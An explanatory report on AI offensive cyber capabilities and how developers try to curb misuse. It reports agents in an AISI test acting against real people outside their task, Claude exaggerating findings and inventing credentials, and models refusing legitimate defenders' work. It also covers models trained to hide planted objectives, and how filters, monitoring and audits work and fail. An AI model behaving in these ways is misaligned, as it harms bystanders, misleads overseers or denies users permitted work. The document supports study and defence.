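AISI responded by building harder simulations. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved its hardest simulation so far, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers gave it stronger security and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did.

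The models received a goal and had to work out the rest, which included running experiments and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this kind of research in its earlier simulations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a run typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run. The simulation had taken five months to build.

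Several things made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AISI, as quoted in The Jakarta Post, still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models might do better with a larger budget or help from a skilled person. AISI may have underestimated their abilities while also giving them an easier target than a company with an alert security team.

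Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) interpreted the results similarly. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that they don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The simulation's lack of a security team is therefore less of a reason to dismiss the result for organisations that have nobody watching their systems at night.

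Irregular's tests give some support to Haigh's point about evasion. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most kinds of task, but the two were almost equal on evasion exercises, at 52% and 51%. A model can get better at breaking in without improving as much at staying hidden.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what the biology trials tried to estimate. The omission matters less when a model can complete the whole attack, because a novice with unrestricted access to it would mainly need to give it a target and a goal. But most real attacks also require choices that the simulation leaves out, such as which organisation to target and how to profit from the stolen data.

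Realistic tests can do harm. In one evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around October 1, after limiting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

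### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework, and had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, making Astra the first model to receive it.

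A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI restricts the most advanced of these abilities, so not every customer can use them.

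Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench may overstate its ability. The test provides 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 and checks whether a model can exploit them, but OpenAI thinks Astra may have learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it also found two previously unreported flaws.

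Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on systems with all their protections in place. The lack of successful attacks on these systems is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser and operating system results.

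The two companies may have used different standards for what counts as hardened, and they ran different tests. OpenAI let Astra divide its work among up to 64 additional agents and run for more than a day. But OpenAI's published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system, which is limited public support for a condition that requires success against "many" systems. Zero Energy later provided independent support for the second condition, though only in a simulation with no security team.

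The rating seems reasonable as a precaution. OpenAI might benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's judgement to some extent, because it wrote the conditions, ran many of the tests and decided whether Astra had passed.

### Attacks by real people

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each attack.

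Some outside security experts doubted this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other organisations would need in order to look for the same intruders, which made its claims hard to check. Critics also asked how much was new, since attackers have automated parts of their work for years. Anthropic itself said that Claude had exaggerated some findings and invented login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

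Even if the 80% to 90% estimate is right, it measures how the group divided its work between people and AI, not how much uplift AI provided. A state-sponsored group might have carried out the same attacks with more staff. The estimate would be more worrying if it meant that the group could attack many more organisations with its existing staff.

In the autumn of 2026, governments began reporting AI-assisted attacks on their own systems. The European Commission detected one on October 22 and temporarily shut down several applications. Most were working again by November 19, though the Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reported that some were still offline.

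The EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found that the attackers had used ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing program, meant to help security staff look for weaknesses in networks they have permission to test. It uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has since reported that hackers linked to China and North Korea have used ARTEX.

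Canada discovered a breach of its online system for export permits on November 25 and restored the service three days later. The same week, an attack forced part of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that Canada has not named the attackers, linked the breach to other attacks or said whether the attackers took any information.

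These cases are useful evidence because the victims reported them, whereas GTG-1002 was reported by the company whose product was misused. But the governments have published few technical details, and Canada says only that the attackers appear to have used AI. It adds that many of the techniques and flaws were already well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. American and Czech government systems went offline around the same time, though it isn't clear that AI was involved.

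### Have attackers or defenders gained more?

Attackers' and defenders' gains from AI are hard to measure from public evidence. A successful attack on a government makes the news, but an attack that fails because someone fixed a flaw last month usually doesn't. Mozilla has fixed real flaws, but nobody knows how many of them attackers would otherwise have found. Tests such as The Last Ones don't resolve this because they measure attacks against targets without AI-assisted defence.

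One way to compare attackers and defenders is by speed. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version. ExploitBench imitates this by giving the model both the flawed software and its fix. Astra's results suggest that the time between a public fix and a working attack could become very short.

The effect depends on how quickly an organisation installs fixes. Suppose attackers used to need 10 days to turn a published fix into a working attack and now need 12 hours. The table shows how long different organisations would be vulnerable to that attack.

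| Time taken to install the fix | Days at risk if an attack takes 10 days to build | Days at risk if it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 0 | 6.5 |
| 14 days | 4 | 13.5 |
| 60 days | 50 | 59.5 |

The slowest organisation was already in serious trouble, so faster attacks worsen its position relatively little. An organisation that installs fixes within a week loses much more, because its routine no longer protects it. The numbers are invented, but the example helps explain Haigh's advice in Infosecurity Magazine to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

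Large software companies are best placed to follow that advice because they can use AI to find flaws in their own code and deliver the repairs through automatic updates. A small manufacturer may depend on an old program whose maker has gone out of business, and may have no one to restart a machine if an update breaks it. Haigh recommends taking such systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them, but the manufacturer may need the program to fill its orders.

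Lower costs could also make small organisations more attractive targets. Suppose one attack in ten succeeds. If each attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour, a successful break-in has to be worth more than $50,000 for the attacker to profit. At $168 per attempt, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, it only has to be worth more than $1,680. Real attacks have other costs, and a simulation can't show what fraction would succeed. But Canada's cybersecurity centre reports that attackers increasingly use automated tools to repeat several stages of an attack against many targets.

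On the evidence so far, the makers of major software have probably gained a lot, especially those with early access to the best models. Organisations that depend on slow manual updates have probably become easier to attack. Judging which effect is larger would require data on how quickly organisations install fixes and how attackers got in.

The advantage of early access is also temporary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed models, which people can use only through the developer. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, in longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight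 models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the leading American models. AISI's comparison is weaker on the longer simulations because there are only a few of them. A model may also get stuck in these simulations because it is bad at managing long tasks, rather than because it lacks a particular cyber skill.

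Open-weight models can be much cheaper as well. On exercises that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The lower price helps defenders with small budgets, but it also helps attackers. Defenders can also run such a model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

Safeguards in open-weight models are often weak even before anyone removes them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. AISI also met little resistance when it tested open-weight models.

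AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Several months may be too short for a hospital that has to find the money to replace old equipment. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar abilities would have appeared between August and November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the period would be January to April 2027. These dates are extrapolations, and AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jump that began with Mythos Preview.

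## How do developers try to keep the benefit and block the harm?

Developers combine several safeguards because each one lets some harmful requests through and blocks some legitimate ones. GovAI's August 2026 report, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five: filtering the training data, further training that shapes how a model responds, monitoring, limits on access, and tests before release that help a company decide how strict to be. Determined users sometimes get past these safeguards. Clifford warns policymakers in *Preventing AI Misuse* that none of the available methods are "wholly reliable".

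Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds an unfamiliar program on a server and asks a model what the program does. An intruder who wanted to improve it might ask the same question. Whether the analyst gets an answer depends partly on the developer's earlier decisions, starting with the choice of training data.

### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, a developer can use software to remove documents on dangerous subjects, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, from the data it has collected. The team that designed new phages with AI similarly left disease-causing viruses out of its training data.

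In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did no worse on unrelated ones. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of material the filter removed, more than ten times as much as models with other built-in protections could withstand. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in a request. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

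Filtering is worst for people who work on the filtered subject. A vaccine researcher may find that the model contains little information about the virus she studies, and proving her identity won't give her access to information the model doesn't have. The loss would be greater in cybersecurity. A model trained without any text about malicious software would be little use to the hospital's analyst, and it would probably write less secure code too.

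### Training a model to refuse

A developer usually starts with a written policy on what its model may do, then trains the model on example requests and suitable responses. The policy has to cover requests that nobody anticipated, and models don't always apply it consistently. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its opening lines.

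Refusal training can still be very effective. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with OpenAI's separate filters running and 2.0% for approved defenders, for whom OpenAI removes those filters. Nearly all the refusals on this test must therefore have come from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test itself. The test included only advanced requests, so these figures don't measure how the models respond to everyday defensive questions.

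Other models rarely refuse when they work as agents. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 20 offensive challenges, with five attempts at each. Six of the models refused at most 5% of the time, and three of those six, including Claude Opus 4.5, never refused.

### When models refuse defenders

The most detailed study of the opposite error is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It uses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect working computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers analysed the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3, and counted every refusal as a mistake because the competition's organisers had authorised the students' work.

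The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused far more often on some of the tasks that matter most in an attack:

| Task | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening, or making a computer's settings more secure | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But they were reacting to more than keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, and another to predict them from attack-related terms and claims of authorisation. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, the program that used meaning would rate the refused one as more likely to be refused about 83% of the time. The other program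 managed 57%, little better than chance. The models seem to have learned to avoid anything that resembles an attack, as defenders' questions often do.

When students said they were authorised, the models refused 21.8% of their prompts, compared with 11.6% otherwise. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation and resubmitted those prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That suggests the claims made refusals more likely, perhaps because dishonest users make them too. But the rate might have fallen anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, and Campbell and colleagues don't report results for prompts resubmitted unchanged.

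The study shows that over-refusal was common in these models, but it doesn't establish how often defenders encounter it today. All three models date from 2024. Each conversation was a single prompt, so students couldn't explain further, and the competition's prompts may not resemble those of a professional security team.

The refusal rates are also probably too high. Software identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, and in a check of 200 responses it labelled 50% as refusals, while human judges labelled 35%. Reducing every rate by the same proportion wouldn't correct this, because the checked responses evidently contained many more refusals than the full set.

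Campbell and colleagues didn't test prompts from attackers either, so their study can't show whether the models refused attackers more often than defenders. It also doesn't show that refusals left any system less secure. They describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its score but don't report the result.

More recent reports suggest that the problem persists. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face's staff had the same problem after the break-in a month earlier.

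### What a refusal policy could look at

Campbell and colleagues want models to take a user's intent and authorisation into account. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, think stated intentions are too unreliable for that. They suggest that developers judge the technical content of a request on five points:

- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
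- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the response would supply
- how much the response could improve someone's security
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

For example, checking a company's code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for security flaws contributes a little, and writing a working exploit for each flaw contributes much more. A model that also found targets and ran the exploits against them would be doing nearly the whole attack.

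These ratings depend on expert judgment, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge, and each developer still has to decide how much risk to accept. The approach gives a developer a reason to refuse the last of these requests without refusing the second. It helps less with the hospital's analyst, because an intruder's request would look the same. Somebody has to check who she is, which is hard to do well within the conversation.

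### Filters on requests and answers

Many companies also run classifiers, which are separate models that check a request, an answer or both and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. A company can update a classifier without retraining the main model and can make it stricter for some customers than for others.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested a Claude model with 10,000 prompts designed to get harmful answers. Adding classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic generated the prompts itself, and real attackers may be more inventive. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American and British government institutes later tested several versions of the classifiers for weaknesses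 before the company released new models.

Developers can redirect requests that a classifier flags instead of blocking them. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model. An honest user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a weaker answer instead of none.

### Why most alarms are false

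An extra refusal rate of 0.38 percentage points sounds tiny, but a popular service handles a great many requests and very few of them are malicious. Here is an example with invented figures. A company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The share of flagged requests that are really malicious is

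$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.005 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about 1 in 500. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth helps a lot, but most alarms are still false.

| | Original filter | A tenth of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are malicious | 1 in 527 | 1 in 54 |
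| Staff time at three minutes per flag | 2,500 hours a day | 255 hours a day |

If the filter only blocks the requests it flags, the company can perhaps tolerate 50,000 mistakes among 10 million requests. Closing every flagged account would be indefensible, because it would punish hundreds of honest customers for each dishonest one.

The average rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose security staff send 100,000 of the 10 million requests and receive 40,000 of the 50,000 false alarms, because their work looks most like an attack. The filter then blocks 40% of their requests and only about 0.1% of everyone else's. The company could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 0.5% while its product was close to useless for security staff.

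### Judging accounts over time

A company can learn much more by looking at an account's requests together. Suppose 500,000 accounts each send 20 requests a day, and the 100 malicious requests all come from five of them. The filter will flag about 19 of the 20 requests from each malicious account, while an ordinary account will average one flag every ten days.

If false alarms occur independently, a rule that reports every account with at least one flag in a day will include about 48,000 ordinary accounts. Requiring three flags reduces that to about 67, and requiring five means reporting an ordinary account only about once every six weeks. Each rule would almost certainly still catch all five malicious accounts. The improvement comes from counting each account's flags together, with no change in the filter's accuracy.

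Monitoring can also reveal harm that no single request contains. Linder and colleagues point out that requests that each contribute little to an attack can contribute a lot together, and cite the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The virus researcher whom Anthropic reported in September 2026 also spread the work over many messages.

Such cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses. Monitoring also depends on how the company responds to warnings, and OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

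The calculation also has an important weakness, because real false alarms aren't independent. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack a client's systems with permission, will trigger the filter repeatedly, so counting flags would single her out as reliably as it would a criminal. To confirm that she is a penetration tester, the company has to ask for evidence from outside the conversation.

### Trusted access

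Trusted access gives verified users capabilities that other users can't access. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Ee, Covino and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a version called differential access. Developers would promote low-risk tools to defenders, manage access to riskier ones, and keep the most dangerous from nearly everyone.

In 2026, the large companies began limiting access to some cybersecurity tools to vetted or selected users. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). It gave selected companies the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws before others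 had similar tools. Glasswing started with about 50 members, and Anthropic later began expanding it to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger. The partners' figure comes from a survey of some of them, and according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), those partners classified their findings in different ways. The counts also don't show how many flaws the partners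 repaired, or how many an attacker would have discovered.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its less capable models. Mariano-Florentino Cuellar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, has since called Glasswing an "initial effort" and the new programme a better approach, according to Rediff. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Both companies offer different levels of access depending on the customer's work.

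| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on their own or clients' systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
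| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development, with specialised models |

Applicants have to prove more at higher levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government ID and possibly a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who test its systems by attacking them, has to show evidence of its security programme and its testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has delayed its answers to Red Team applications. Work for clients needs separate approval.

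Account security matters more here than usual, since a criminal who stole an account would face the same reduced safeguards as its owner. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived access credentials.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each, under different levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for a user outside the programme. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat reports a 67.6% success rate without any safeguards, so the filters offered no measurable protection on this test for a user with Red Team Access. At that level,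 safety depends on whether Anthropic approved the right people and notices when one of them misuses the model.

Every task in that test was an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often Defense Access interrupts a defender's legitimate work. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get some mistaken refusals.

### Who gets left out

Independent researchers have long found serious flaws in other people's software, sometimes under a pseudonym. They can get Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue if they identify themselves, but neither company's standard application offers individuals the higher level of access. Daybreak Blue also doesn't currently reduce refusals on Astra, so individuals don't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's most capable models. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton), a security researcher compares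 the access system to the identity checks that banks run on their customers, and notes that offensive research can no longer come from an anonymous account.

The companies can reply that a criminal would want anonymity, and that the lower levels cover most defensive work. They have also made some allowance for smaller applicants. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can offer Anthropic other evidence, such as its testers' certificates and a recent client report. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source software maintainers.

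A small hospital with no analyst is harder to help. It would need to hire a security firm. Anthropic allows approved firms to use the models for clients if the firm's own staff run them and review the results, but it doesn't yet approve products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

Access is a further worry for foreign governments and companies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes "middle powers" as anxious about their cybersecurity and urges them to work together. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including whether someone could force it to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. It reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, so a European power company could depend on American officials for the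 best test of its own grid's security.

Masnick reports that in June 2026 Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after releasing them, because the Trump administration had imposed export controls on the models. Cuellar told a conference in India that countries need confidence that nobody will switch off their access, but a company can't provide that confidence on its own if its government can overrule it.

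### Privacy and the power to refuse

Judging accounts over time requires records of what users ask, and a security team's records are unusually sensitive. A penetration tester's conversations might describe unrepaired flaws in a bank's systems. Some organisations therefore have agreements that prevent the AI company from keeping any of their data. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, listed those organisations as ineligible for the verification programme.

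Anthropic has since relaxed this rule for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also plans to let eligible companies keep the records in cloud storage they control. This should reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic, but most participants still have to accept monitoring. A single request reveals so little that a company probably couldn't offer these capabilities safely without some monitoring.

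The companies also write the rules, judge the applications and decide who has broken the rules. Anthropic's terms let it narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company judges the new application. A security firm that builds its business on one of these models could lose much of its income because of a false alarm. Cybernews' *Reddit cybersecurity pros fear Anthropic’s AI plan could hollow out cyber* reports that some Reddit users also worry about depending on a few providers that could later raise their prices.

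One reply is that somebody has to decide, and the developer has the best information about its models and the misuse it sees. Anthropic also publishes its criteria in some detail, and a customer it rejects can apply to OpenAI. Cuellar himself says that AI should be regulated and that governments should have a role. These are better reasons for having a gatekeeper than for leaving every decision to the company. Allowing outside appeals would take relatively little effort and would especially help a firm that loses its access in the middle of a job.

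### When the weights are public

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Once the developer releases the weights (the trained parameters), it has no accounts to monitor and no way to withdraw access. It can publish a filter with the model, but it can't make anyone use it. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but a small amount of further training can overwrite it.

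Data filtering lasts better because every copy of the model lacks the removed knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* is encouraging because it tested filtered models against people who could retrain them. But someone with enough data, computing power and patience could presumably teach a model what the filter removed. The method also still suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can also test a model and decide not to release its weights. Those tests need to assume that users will remove the refusals, and they matter more than tests of a hosted model because the developer can't correct a mistake later.

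Openness also has safety benefits, some of which answer the objections to trusted access. An organisation that runs its own model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, can keep sensitive records in-house, and no company or foreign government can turn the model off in an emergency. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, Andrei Kucharavy, the security lead for Switzerland's Apertus model, says open models could reduce the advantage of the few organisations with access to systems like Mythos. Apertus can find vulnerabilities, suggest repairs and reconstruct an incident from logs, although he concedes that it wasn't designed for security and has considerable limitations.

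Apertus is more open than most. Its developers have published the training code and information about the training data along with the weights, so outsiders can investigate where the model's knowledge came from. Researchers can also study an open model's internal activity and test ways to make it safer without a company's permission. Users of a closed model have to rely on the developer's account for much of this.

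Whether a release is worth the risk depends on what the model adds to those already available. A model slightly better than existing open models changes little for an attacker, but the first one that can break into a defended network could change a lot. A developer that is unsure can run the model on its own servers first and give defenders time to use it.

Safeguards outside the model still work after the model is released. The Frontier Model Forum stresses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that society needs these safeguards alongside technical ones. A company that screens synthetic DNA orders can stop a dangerous one regardless of which model helped write it, and a patched server is safe from an exploit for the old flaw even if the attacker's model never refuses a request.

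## What does an alignment audit leave unexamined?

If an alignment audit finds no unintended goals or habits in a model, the auditors have still learned very little about who might misuse it, how much it would help them, or whether anything would stop them. Misuse risk depends mostly on those facts, which is the main argument for auditing more than alignment.

### Searching for a hidden objective

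An ordinary model is a poor test of an auditor's skill because nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Researchers therefore plant an objective in a model and have other people look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025. Marks's team gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores by unintended means and trained it to conceal this. Four teams of auditors investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

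People can play this game only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. For example, some models flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

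The agent could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had | Share of runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a second model that wrote many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |
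| Chat and a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best ways of questioning it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false reports.

The results also depended on how the team planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident during training. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and might do better with a stronger model.

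A clean result should reduce an auditor's suspicion but not remove it. If one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of these faults and never raises a false alarm, a model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of having a fault.

Companies rely on results of this kind. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase its alignment risk. An essay on Redwood Research's blog points out that this conclusion depends on the assessment being reliable, and argues that neither capability evaluations nor auditing games are strong evidence of its reliability. Anthropic has also tested a light version of its pre-release audit in a blind game, with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The company hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, so the game can't show whether the audit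 would catch a saboteur that hides.

### What a clean result leaves open

None of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* involves helping a user who wants to cause harm, so an auditor could find every one of them without learning whether the models would write exploits for anyone who asked.

Some alignment assessments do look at misuse. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it found that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, "especially around misuse". The testers had disabled some of the safeguards outside the models. This makes sense for studying the models themselves, but the results can't show whether a criminal using the finished product would have got the same answers, or how much those answers would have helped.

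Refusals also matter differently in alignment and misuse audits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), testers gave Claude models tasks designed to reveal whether they would sabotage research, and two of the models often refused. An auditor learns little about sabotage from a refusal, but one looking for misuse wants to know how often the model refuses and how long a determined user would need to get an answer anyway.

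### Adding up misuse risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute writes in its draft guidelines that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They also depend on what malicious people want and what resources they have, how companies build the model into products, and how well society can defend itself.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much these other factors matter. Let $n$ be the number of attempts at some serious crime each year, $p_0$ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and $p_1$ the chance with the model's full help. If a share $s$ of the attempts get past the safeguards, the model adds

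$$n \times s \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

successful crimes a year. With 1,000 attempts, and full help raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, a model without safeguards adds 2 successes. If only one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards, it adds 0.2.

The company could achieve that tenfold reduction with filters and identity checks, without changing the model. An alignment audit would give the same result before and after the company added them. The table lists two more possibilities.

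| Situation | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 | None |
| Everyone gets full help | 3 | 2 |
| One attempt in ten gets past the safeguards | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The same safeguards, but the model's reputation attracts 500 more attempts | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| The same safeguards and 1,000 attempts, but better outside defences halve every attempt's chance | 0.6 | 0.1 |

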